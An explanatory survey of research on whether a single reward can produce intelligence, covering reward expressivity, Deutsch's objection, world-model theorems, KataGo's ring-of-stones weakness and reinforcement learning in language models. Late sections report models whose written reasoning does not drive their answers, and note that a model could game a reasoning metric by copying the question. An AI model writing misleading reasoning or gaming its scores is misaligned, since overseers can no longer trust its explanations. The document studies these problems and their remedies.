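They also argue that separate scores for each aim help an agent learn, even when one number expresses the goal perfectly. An agent that sees only its total has no record of what each aim contributed. When the owner decides that care matters more than it used to, that agent has to start learning again, whereas an agent with separate scores may already know which way of working is the most careful. This is a considerable advantage for an agent meant to achieve many goals.

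The biological evidence is less clear. Vamplew and colleagues agree that evolution selects only for reproductive fitness, but note that it has produced animals with many separate drives. Even the appetite for salt depends on several signals, including taste and the concentration of the blood. They take this as evidence that intelligence needs many rewards. It could also be evidence that one external criterion is enough to create many internal rewards, roughly as Silver and colleagues believe.

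### What a reward can express

Besides the task of always moving in one direction, Abel and colleagues give a smaller one that no standard reward can express, with two situations and two actions. For example, a light might alternate between red and green whatever the agent does, while the agent chooses between buttons A and B. The designer wants the agent to press a different button for each colour, but does not mind which button goes with which colour.

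Let R(A) be the total discounted reward from always pressing A at red, G(B) the total from always pressing B at green, and so on. A policy's value is the sum of its two parts, and therefore

[R(A) + G(B)] + [R(B) + G(A)] = [R(A) + G(A)] + [R(B) + G(B)]

The left side has the two acceptable policies, and the right side has the two unacceptable ones, which use the same button throughout. Because the sums are equal, the acceptable policies cannot both be better than the unacceptable ones. If the designer makes both acceptable policies optimal, the unacceptable ones become optimal too.

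Such tasks are common. Abel and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task or reports that none exists. They ran it on batches of 200 random tasks in small environments, mostly with four situations and three actions, and in nearly every batch some tasks had no suitable reward. This happened more often when a task's acceptable policies were less alike. Some tasks became expressible when the acceptable policies no longer had to be equally good, as long as each was better than every unacceptable one. The two-button task has no suitable reward even under this looser requirement.

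Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their axiom about time, since the better button at green depends on what the agent pressed at red. The remedy is again to include the last action in the observation. Their theorem says exactly what the five axioms provide. Write *u* for the value of a history, *t* for one step of experience and *h* for everything that follows. The axioms hold if and only if there are a reward *r* and a discount γ, between 0 and 1, such that

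u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

and the preferred gamble between histories is always the one with the higher expected value of *u*. The discount may differ from one kind of step to another. Without the axiom about time, the other four still give each complete history a value, and a designer could pay the agent the change in that value after every step. But working out the payment would take a perfect memory of everything that had happened.

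Some of the axioms rule out goals that people take seriously. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward can encode a purpose only if all its aims can be compared with one another, and some philosophers think justice and mercy cannot be. This is a problem for anyone who wants to instruct machines by reward. It does not undermine Silver and colleagues' argument, because they need only one reward that takes intelligence to maximise, and counting pebbles satisfies all five axioms.

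Another example from Abel and colleagues, in which the designer wants an agent that would act correctly in a situation that never arises, matters more for understanding. No reward can favour this agent over an otherwise identical one that would act wrongly there, because both always collect the same amount. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that policies leading to the same histories are equally good. That is reasonable if only results matter. But we judge understanding by how a system would handle cases it has not met, and a reward can influence behaviour in those cases only indirectly, by making the agent face so many others that shallow habits stop working.

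The hypothesis therefore depends heavily on the variety of the environment. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, object that agents optimised for a single task reward often struggle with tasks outside their training. This describes AlphaZero well, but Silver and colleagues would expect a narrow environment to produce a narrow agent. Nobody has run the decisive experiment, which would train an agent with one simple reward and no human data in a world as varied as the real one. Later theorems about world models can't replace this experiment because they assume an agent that already succeeds at many goals.

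### Deutsch's objection

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped to found quantum computing, thinks that "defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it" is wrong in principle as a way to build a thinking machine (*Beyond Reward and Punishment*, 2019). He follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. They have no test that defines in advance what a true explanation looks like. Their objectives are also ideas, which they revise as they go. Deutsch argues that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's design of 1948 has come from confining the program's attention more tightly to moves that lead to checkmate. A thinking machine, by contrast, could decide in mid-game to play for the most interesting position, or invent a new game.

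AlphaZero is a fair test of the part about chess. Like earlier chess programs, it aimed only at checkmate, yet it found strategies that surprised grandmasters. A fixed goal evidently leaves room for new ideas about how to reach it. AlphaProof is closer to Popper's account, because it proposed proofs and a checker rejected the bad ones. But Deutsch is right that neither program could question its goal. AlphaZero could not consider whether to play something else, and AlphaProof's reward did not depend on which theorems were worth proving or whether a proof explained anything.

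Deutsch's own history of the human mind makes the general conclusion harder to accept. On his account, the ability to create explanations evolved because it let people copy complicated skills from their elders. To copy someone lighting a fire, for example, a learner has to guess what the groove in the wood and the dry kindling are for. Natural selection therefore produced creatures that explain, even though it only favoured whatever spread genes. Silver and colleagues expect something very similar of the pebble collector, with understanding emerging because it helps with something else. Deutsch says that repeating the process in a computer would be monstrous because it would involve vast suffering, but he does not say that it would fail.

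Deutsch says that for hundreds of thousands of years people were capable of invention but invented almost nothing, because their societies punished every departure from custom and they used their creativity to conform. The evidence for this is thin, and other writers put more weight on the small size of early populations. If Deutsch is right, a reward can produce a mind that can explain things and then discourage it from explaining anything new.

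Deutsch also made two claims in 2019 that are now out of date: that no AI could imitate unfamiliar complex behaviour as early humans did, and that programs had no idea what they were doing. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of games it had never seen and wrote them down in its own notation. This shows that training towards measurable objectives can produce at least some explanatory knowledge. It does not show that reward was responsible, because the training combined reward with prediction.

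### Rewards from experience

Four years after "Reward is enough", Silver and Sutton returned to the question of which rewards to use. They mainly object to human prejudgement, where an expert rates an answer without seeing its results. An agent trained on such ratings cannot learn a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They propose grounded rewards, which measure consequences in the world. A health assistant's reward might combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity, and a materials scientist's might depend on the measured strength of a new alloy. People can still supply the reward if they report on consequences. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

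In their 2025 paper, Silver and Sutton still claim that one reward, pursued well enough, might produce broad intelligence. But they now admit that a single reward "does not on the surface appear to meet the requirements" of an AI that people can direct as they like. An agent that excels at collecting pebbles would be no help to someone who wanted to learn Spanish. They therefore make the reward adjustable. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs the reward as a single number. The network might calculate that number from heart rate, sleep and steps when the user asks to get fitter, or from exam results when the user asks for help with Spanish.

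Training then runs on two levels. The agent learns to maximise the current reward, while the user's reports of satisfaction gradually change that reward. If the fitness assistant raises the step count by exhausting its user, the user's complaints should shift weight from steps to sleep. This partly answers Vamplew and colleagues, because the aims can change and need not be combined as a weighted sum. Silver and Sutton also want the agent to have a world model that predicts the separate signals, such as heart rate and sleep. Such a model could let it plan for a new combination without starting again. They add in a footnote that one may still regard the user's feedback as the single overall reward and everything else as a means to it. The 2021 hypothesis survives in that form, but the reward is now something like human satisfaction, which is very different from collecting pebbles.

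They believe this arrangement would let people correct a badly chosen reward before it did serious harm, though they concede that this isn't guaranteed. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes has disputed the plan.

Silver and Sutton are also more explicit than the 2021 paper about the limits of what reward had achieved by itself. Agents trained in simulators mastered Go, poker and video games, but did not progress to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards. AI gained breadth by imitating human text. Sutton is a critic of language models, and both he and Silver think that imitation cannot take AI far beyond what people already know. They therefore hope to combine the breadth of human data with AlphaZero's capacity for discovery.

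It is still unknown how much experience an agent would need to become generally intelligent by maximising one reward. Grounded rewards make the problem more pressing because they can be slow to arrive. Silver and Sutton point out that drug trials cannot be completed overnight, and they welcome this delay because it might slow AI that improves itself, though it would also slow their own agents. A proof checker could judge millions of AlphaProof's attempts, but a health assistant gets data on a night's sleep only the next morning.

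## Does success at many goals require knowledge of how the world works?

The maze agent reaches its exit without a world model, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that reliably achieves enough different goals must encode one, even if nobody designed it to. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that an agent does not need a model when it can look at the world itself, and that intelligent behaviour in general could come from fast loops between perception and action. Richens, Abel and colleagues accept that this view has done well, because developers have since trained agents that handle a wide range of tasks without an explicit model.

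### Failure rate and goal depth

The theorem concerns worlds with a finite number of states, which the agent can see in full. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model in this setting is a list of estimates of those probabilities.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually, or to take a certain action in that state. Richens and colleagues combine simple goals into harder ones, in sequence and as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which requires a series of steps to all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to weigh the chance that the repair fails against the chance that no engineer is around. The goal depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

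The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 achieves it at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent keeps to this rate on every goal up to depth *n*. Then, for every transition probability *p* in the world, anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate *p̂* that satisfies

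|p̂ − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The calculation needs no access to the agent's internal workings, and it works however the developers trained the agent.

### Turning choices into probabilities

The proof relies on either-or goals that make the agent bet. Suppose a door sticks, and a push opens it with probability 0.3. The agent must first press one of two buttons and then push the door ten separate times. If it presses the left button, it succeeds when the door opens at most *k* times, and if it presses the right button, it succeeds when the door opens more than *k* times. The agent cannot affect how often the door opens, so only the choice of button requires knowledge.

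| *k* | Chance of success after pressing left | Chance of success after pressing right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

A perfect agent presses right when *k* is 2 or less and left when it is 3 or more. An examiner who sees only which button the agent presses can divide the switching point, 3, by the ten pushes to get an estimate of 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may press the worse button whenever that button offers at least half the better one's chance of success, which is the case when *k* is 2 or 3. Its switch to the left button could therefore come at 2, 3 or 4, giving an estimate of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. The examiner recovers the whole model by repeating this for every state, action and outcome.

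The general bound follows from a standard inequality in statistics. The door opens *pN* times on average in *N* pushes, and an agent with failure rate δ must switch within √[Np(1 − p)/(1 − δ)] of that average. Dividing this distance by *N* gives the maximum error in the estimate of *p*. Each push takes two sub-goals, one for the push and one for its result, and the button adds one more, so *N* pushes need a depth of 2*N* + 1, which gives the formula above.

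### How accurate the model has to be

At a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 51, which allows 25 pushes, the largest possible error on a probability of 0.5 is about 0.105. The table shows how this limit changes.

| Failure rate | Goal depth | Largest error when *p* = 0.5 | Largest error when *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 5,001 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 0.316 | 0.063 |
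| 0.9 | 5,001 | 0.032 | 0.006 |

Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that does a tenth as well as the best possible agent on sequences of 5,001 sub-goals must encode a more accurate model than one that does nine-tenths as well on sequences of 51.

An agent may succeed at many goals without distinguishing a rare event from an impossible one, which is a serious gap if the event is a brake failure. At depth 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the possible error on a probability of 0.01 is about 0.021, which is larger than the probability itself. In the door test with 25 pushes, even a perfect agent would press the same buttons for every probability below about 0.027, because the door would probably stay shut every time.

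Agents judged only on immediate outcomes need no model of the world. Richens and colleagues prove this in a second theorem, about goals that the agent must achieve at the next step. They consider a world where every action has the same effect. Every choice is then optimal, whether the chance of reaching a given room is 0.01 or 0.99, so the agent's choices carry no information about that chance. More generally, an agent pursuing immediate goals has to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work.

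### Many goals or one

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calls the class of goals with buttons and doors unnatural and points out that success at them is equivalent to modelling the individual probabilities. These goals are indeed rather odd, since pressing the left button is close to answering a question about the door. An agent could be good at cooking, driving and chess but bad at these bets.

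*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that much simpler goals are enough. The agent chooses between two sequences, such as one successful push or several failed pushes in a row. With the sticking door, the chance of one success is 0.3, compared with 0.34 for three failures in a row and 0.24 for four. A perfect agent therefore prefers three failures to one success, but one success to four failures. Only success probabilities between about 0.276 and 0.318 are consistent with both choices. These goals are less contrived than the originals, but they are still bets on one probability.

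Harwood and colleagues ask what success at a single reward requires. They imagine an observer who knows nothing about a world and then learns which policy earns the most reward there. If the world has *s* states and *m* actions, and the policy picks one fixed action in each state, the observer gains exactly *s* × log₂ *m* bits of information about the world. For 20 states and 5 actions this is about 46 bits, whereas a full model of the same world consists of 1,900 independent probabilities. Writing down the policy, which lists one of five actions for each of the 20 states, also takes about 46 bits.

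The result is the same for any reward that varies between states, so choosing a different one would not help. This is a problem for the view that a single reward guarantees a full world model. Silver and colleagues could reply that an agent in a rich world needs a model to find the best policy, and that collecting pebbles involves many sub-goals. That is plausible, but it concerns how the agent learns, and these theorems describe only the policy it ends up with.

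### Uneven agents and hidden states

Real agents do well on some goals and very badly on others, so there may be no useful upper limit on their failure rate that holds for all goals. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent that responds only to its current state will do worse than that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. We therefore can't use the formula to conclude that such an agent's model must be as accurate as we like just by considering deep enough goals.

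Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, on agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. Even so, with goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. But these agents planned with an explicit model that they had built from their experience, so the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model. It is not evidence that training on reward alone would create one.

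*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of the theorem that requires only a low average failure rate and also covers agents that choose partly at random. This version limits only the model's average error, so the model may still be badly wrong in places. Nayebi also stresses that an agent can succeed without making distinctions that its goals never test.

Lu and colleagues accept that an agent's knowledge will be uneven and try to identify which parts are accurate. Their method certifies one transition at a time, using goals that depend on that transition alone. At a depth of 100, it limits the error to 0.67 percentage points in their example, compared with 5.31 for the earlier theorem. However, the examiner must know the transition's true probability or have a good estimate of it. They also built a maze of 625 squares, with a key and a door at certified transitions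 and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. An agent planning with its own incomplete model reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper.

The original theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything. Cifuentes extends it to partly hidden worlds, for failure rates below one half. The extension covers even an agent to which every state looks the same, because the goals have no time limit and the agent can do as well as any other agent by wandering at random after its first bet. The goals also refer to the true state of the world, so the agent may achieve one without being able to tell. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, which is the more natural case.

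Agents in partly hidden worlds also need memory. Suppose two mazes look identical at the junction, but the exit is on the right in one and on the left in the other. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both mazes must reach the junction with a different memory in each. It has to pick up a clue on the way and remember it, but a single stored bit for "left" or "right" would be enough, and that does not amount to a world model. Yamin and colleagues can recover a local model only by assuming that the memory also contains enough to predict the agent's success at a further set of test goals.

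### Cause and effect

Even a perfect list of transition probabilities leaves out part of what people mean by understanding. Suppose that pressing a switch lights a lamp and sounds a buzzer. As long as nobody cuts a wire, an agent can predict both, and achieve any goal that involves them, without knowing whether the lamp's circuit powers the buzzer or the other way round.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had already studied this kind of change in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). They proved that an agent that adapts well to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, which represents what influences what. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains the intuition that to keep control of an outcome while other things change, an agent has to account for whatever influences that outcome, whatever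 influences those influences, and so on.

Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one. This gives designers who want understanding a reason to vary how the environment works during training, not only the task.

Nayebi shows that even then, success at goals can reveal what an action would do, but in general not what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose that half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and harm everyone who would have recovered. A doctor who understood the drug would know which is true, but an agent that decides by recovery rates doesn't need to, because the rates are the same in both cases.

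### Having a model and using it

The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent plans with that model, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense. A table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would. On Queloz and Beckmann's account, such a table would show little understanding, because it would be enormously longer than the model someone could extract from it. No real agent has enough memory for the full table, which is a reason to expect something more compact, but memory limits are not part of the theorem.

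Access to a world model doesn't ensure that an agent uses it well either. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models that handle both images and text a simulator in which they could try out actions before taking them. In tasks such as crossing a frozen lake or pushing boxes onto targets, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct. Some models used it in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, and most did worse on average when they had it, though OpenAI's GPT-5 family was an exception. The models often had trouble deciding when to simulate and what to conclude from the result. They came from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families of 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

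### Chess concepts that AlphaZero learned by winning

The theorem does not cover AlphaZero, which had a single goal and started with the rules, a perfect model of what each move does. It still had to learn, from its reward for winning, which features of a position matter.

McGrath and colleagues (2022) searched AlphaZero's neural network for features that human players use, such as the balance of material and threats of mate, in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. They fitted simple formulas to calculate each feature from the network's internal activity. Many of these formulas became accurate during training, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. This is good evidence that the reward for winning led AlphaZero to learn some of the concepts that people use, but weaker evidence about how it chooses moves, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use.

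In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people lack. They compared the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with inferior ones it had considered, and identified patterns of internal activity that separated the two. They discarded patterns that were common in human games and patterns that another version of the network could not learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried new positions of the same kind, on which all four did better than before.

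Four players are too few to show how large the effect is, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The grandmasters also learned from examples that researchers had selected, since AlphaZero can't explain anything itself. Still, people could learn some of its knowledge and apply it to new cases, which comes close to meeting the requirement that someone else can use an explanation. A reward for winning had produced chess knowledge that the best human players lacked.

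### Rings of stones in Go

Go programs trained in a similar way had a surprising weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, an open-source program that had learned mainly by playing itself and was stronger than any human. The new program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play Go well in the ordinary sense. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The program let KataGo enclose a small group with a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

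The trick also worked against other superhuman programs, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without computer help during play.

A person who understands capture can see that a ring of stones is in danger, because the rule is the same for a group of any shape. KataGo had evidently learned something narrower, which gave the right answer for the groups it usually met. Two strong programs playing to win seldom build large rings and attack them, so the reward did little to train KataGo to judge them correctly. The theorems allow this kind of gap, since they don't require an agent to know about situations that its goals rarely test. KataGo had this gap even though it was given the rules of Go, and so an accurate model of each move, from the start.

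KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with rings to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others. One repeatedly trained new attackers and then trained KataGo to resist them. The other replaced the usual type of neural network with a transformer, the type that language models use. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none held up against a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again variations on the ring. The extra training had taught KataGo to handle particular rings without teaching it the general principle. The transformer had the same weakness, so the narrow range of positions that arise in self-play is a more likely cause than a quirk of one network design.

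## What does a language model learn when it is rewarded for correct answers?

KataGo learned Go mainly by playing itself, but a language model learns from an enormous amount of human text, including many worked solutions, before it is rewarded for a correct answer. When training with verifiable rewards raises its scores, the model may have gained a new ability, or it may just solve more reliably the problems it could already solve occasionally.

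### Eight answers to one problem

The most common method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, as in the simple scheme earlier, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the answer's advantage. Training raises the probability of every word in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one.

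Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to rare results:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
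|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Developers usually also limit each update. For example, training may stop raising a word's probability once it is 20 per cent higher than it was when the model wrote the answer.

The model still learns nothing from a group with no correct answers. If it solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, only about 15 per cent of its groups of eight will contain a correct answer. If it never solves the problem, training on that problem has no effect. The method therefore depends on correct answers that the model already produces at least occasionally, which is why some researchers doubt that it can give the model new abilities.

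### Counting attempts

The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a set of problems is the average over the set. Imagine a set of two problems. A base model solves each of them 2 per cent of the time. After training, the model solves one of them 60 per cent of the time and the other never.

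| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 87% | 50% |

The trained model is fifteen times better than the base model on a single attempt, but the base model is much better with 100 attempts because it can still solve both problems.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions of the same models trained on verifiable rewards. On all six sets of math problems, the trained model did better when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base model overtook it when each had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than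 its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. Another trained model was nearly 30 points ahead with one attempt but lost its lead as the number of attempts grew.

A model that makes enough attempts at a math problem may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, the base model solved 25 problems that it got right less than 5 per cent of the time, and at least one of its solutions was sound for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25 problems that it got right this rarely, and it had at least one sound solution for 23. The result was similar for programming tasks, where a program is very unlikely to pass a whole suite of tests by luck.

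The base models also gave fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Six versions of the training method gave similar results. By contrast, models trained to imitate a stronger model's written solutions learned to solve problems that their base models could not.

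The measurements are convincing, but pass@k is a lenient test of ability. A model that finds the right answer once in 128 attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which answer is right. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would produce any correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Whether a model "can" solve a problem therefore depends on how many attempts count as reasonable.

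### From single steps to longer problems

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that making existing skills more reliable can create a new one. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises its success on each step to 70 per cent, it solves the problem about 17 per cent of the time.

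To test this, the researchers invented four small systems of algebra that were unlikely to have appeared in the models' earlier training. In one of them, the model combines two groups of three letters by adding their positions in the alphabet, counting from A = 0 and returning to A after Z. So A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families for 100 updates, in groups of eight answers, but without dividing by the standard deviation. Every training problem had a single operation, and the 800 test problems had two to five.

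A base model failed some test problems in all 128 of its attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6 per cent of these problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60 per cent on those they solved. The success rate on a whole problem correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96.

The two groups of researchers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the five-step example, the untrained model would have about a 73 per cent chance of failing all 128 attempts, so it would usually count as unable to solve the problem. With 1,000 attempts, it would have a 91 per cent chance of solving it at least once, and the same training would then seem to improve an existing skill. Whether training adds a new skill or improves an existing one therefore depends on how many attempts the untrained model is allowed.

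For long problems, though, it means little to say that the base model already had the ability. A model that gets each step of a 1,000-step proof right 90 per cent of the time would complete the proof about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts, while one with 99.9 per cent accuracy would complete it more than a third of the time. Both models can produce the same steps, but only the second would realistically complete the proof. In this sense reward can create abilities. The ability to combine familiar steps in new problems is part of what the transfer test for understanding measures, although it is a more limited achievement than finding a new kind of step.

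The researchers also helped a good deal by splitting the problems into single operations that the models could sometimes do, and rewarding the models for doing them. If they had trained the model in the example on five-step problems alone, only about 2 per cent of its groups of answers would have contained a correct one.

Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously done well, while Qwen lost little. Because training maximises average reward, it can make a model worse at a few problems if the gain on others is larger. Wang and colleagues think this explains the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed.

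### Borrowing one word in twenty-five

If training mainly rearranges what a base model can already do, researchers should be able to find out what it rearranges. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried this with the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on 120 problems from AIME, an American math competition. Training with rewards had raised the model's single-attempt success rate from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. The researchers then let the base model write the answers but changed some of its choices.

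Their main method runs both models side by side. The base model writes the text, but wherever the trained model would choose a different next word, the method uses the trained model's word instead. These substitutions occurred at about 4 per cent of positions and recovered roughly 90 per cent of the improvement.

| How the answers were written | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
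| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, using its own favourite word wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model, using the trained model's word wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |
| Base model, made to write "Wait" at set points | 4.5% |

The trained model nearly always opens with "Alright", while the base model often starts calculating at once. Opening with "Alright" accounted for about a third of the improvement. Most of the gain came from later choices, which are hard to summarise. Zhang and colleagues looked at successful answers to problems the base model had failed to solve, and found that three-quarters of the words borrowed from the trained model were ordinary changes of wording. Some were more obviously useful, such as a "Wait" in one answer that came just after a total and led to a check for double counting.

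Forcing the base model to write "Wait" by rule hurt its performance. In one version of the experiment, all 282 answers with six or more forced uses of the word were wrong, although the trained model uses it nearly six times per answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the trained model may have a better sense of when its reasoning has gone wrong. That would be a modest form of understanding produced by rewarding correct answers, but the experiment can't rule out that the model has instead learned many small habits that happen to work.

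The experiment is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that reward only sharpens a model. Zhang and colleagues sharpened the base model directly by sampling answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, so that an answer twice as likely as another became sixteen times as likely. On an easier set of problems, this recovered between 18 and 27 per cent of the improvement from reward training in three models. On AIME it gave no consistent benefit. The sampling procedure may explain part of this failure, since the share of answers that ended without a result nearly doubled.

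Zhang and colleagues also repeated the comparison over many attempts:

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The first two columns reproduce the finding of Yue and colleagues, since the trained model's lead disappears by 256 attempts. The last column suggests that a model can keep most of the accuracy without losing so much variety. At 256 attempts, its advantage over the trained model is statistically significant, but its advantage over the base model is not. It also uses more computation because both models run at every word. Zhang and colleagues say that none of this shows that reward creates lines of reasoning the base model could never have found.

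### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

Models trained this way usually write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning leads to the answer, it could explain the answer to people. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures to test whether the reasoning does this.

To compute the first measure, causal importance, researchers cut the reasoning short after each word and make the model answer immediately. If the model gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.9 both before it starts reasoning and at the end, the reasoning made no difference and the score is close to 0. If the probability stays low until the last line, the score is high. For the second measure, sufficiency, they remove the answer from the reasoning and have another model guess it, once with the original question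 and once without. If the two guesses agree, the reasoning counts as complete enough to stand by itself. This test is lenient, because reasoning can pass it with some steps missing.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on 40 kinds of puzzle. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell for 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell for 17. In geometry problems, the trained model wrote out equations and used them. When it had to rotate or crop a grid of numbers, its answers improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

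The researchers then trained the model to answer without reasoning. This version scored about 5 points higher than the version trained to reason on the puzzles where both measures had ended up very low, and 18 points lower on the others. So the reward preserved useful reasoning where the model needed it to get the answer, but gave the model no incentive to keep its reasoning informative where it could do without it.

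A model with a low score for causal importance may still understand the problem, since it could have worked out the answer internally before it began to write. But an examiner can't rely on the written reasoning to find out whether it does. This is close to the opaque understanding that Queloz and Beckmann describe, with the added difficulty that the system supplies a readable explanation that isn't the real one.

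Yu and colleagues tried two remedies, both fairly easy to apply. On eight of the worst puzzles, they first trained the model to imitate 64 explanations written by a stronger model. After the usual reward training, causal importance reached about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the explanations, and sufficiency rose from below 0.1 to about 0.65. The other remedy added one of the two measures to the reward. Reasoning improved on both measures, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also scored the reasoning with any restatement of the question removed, and the improvement remained. These results suggest that the problem comes from rewarding only the answer, and that designers can correct it when they can measure the quality of the reasoning.

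### How far the results apply to frontier systems

All these experiments used small models and short training. Wang and colleagues stopped after 100 updates, and Zhang and colleagues used a model saved at update 460. The largest model that Yue and colleagues compared in this way had 32 billion parameters. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. The model has also helped solve math problems that had been open for years.

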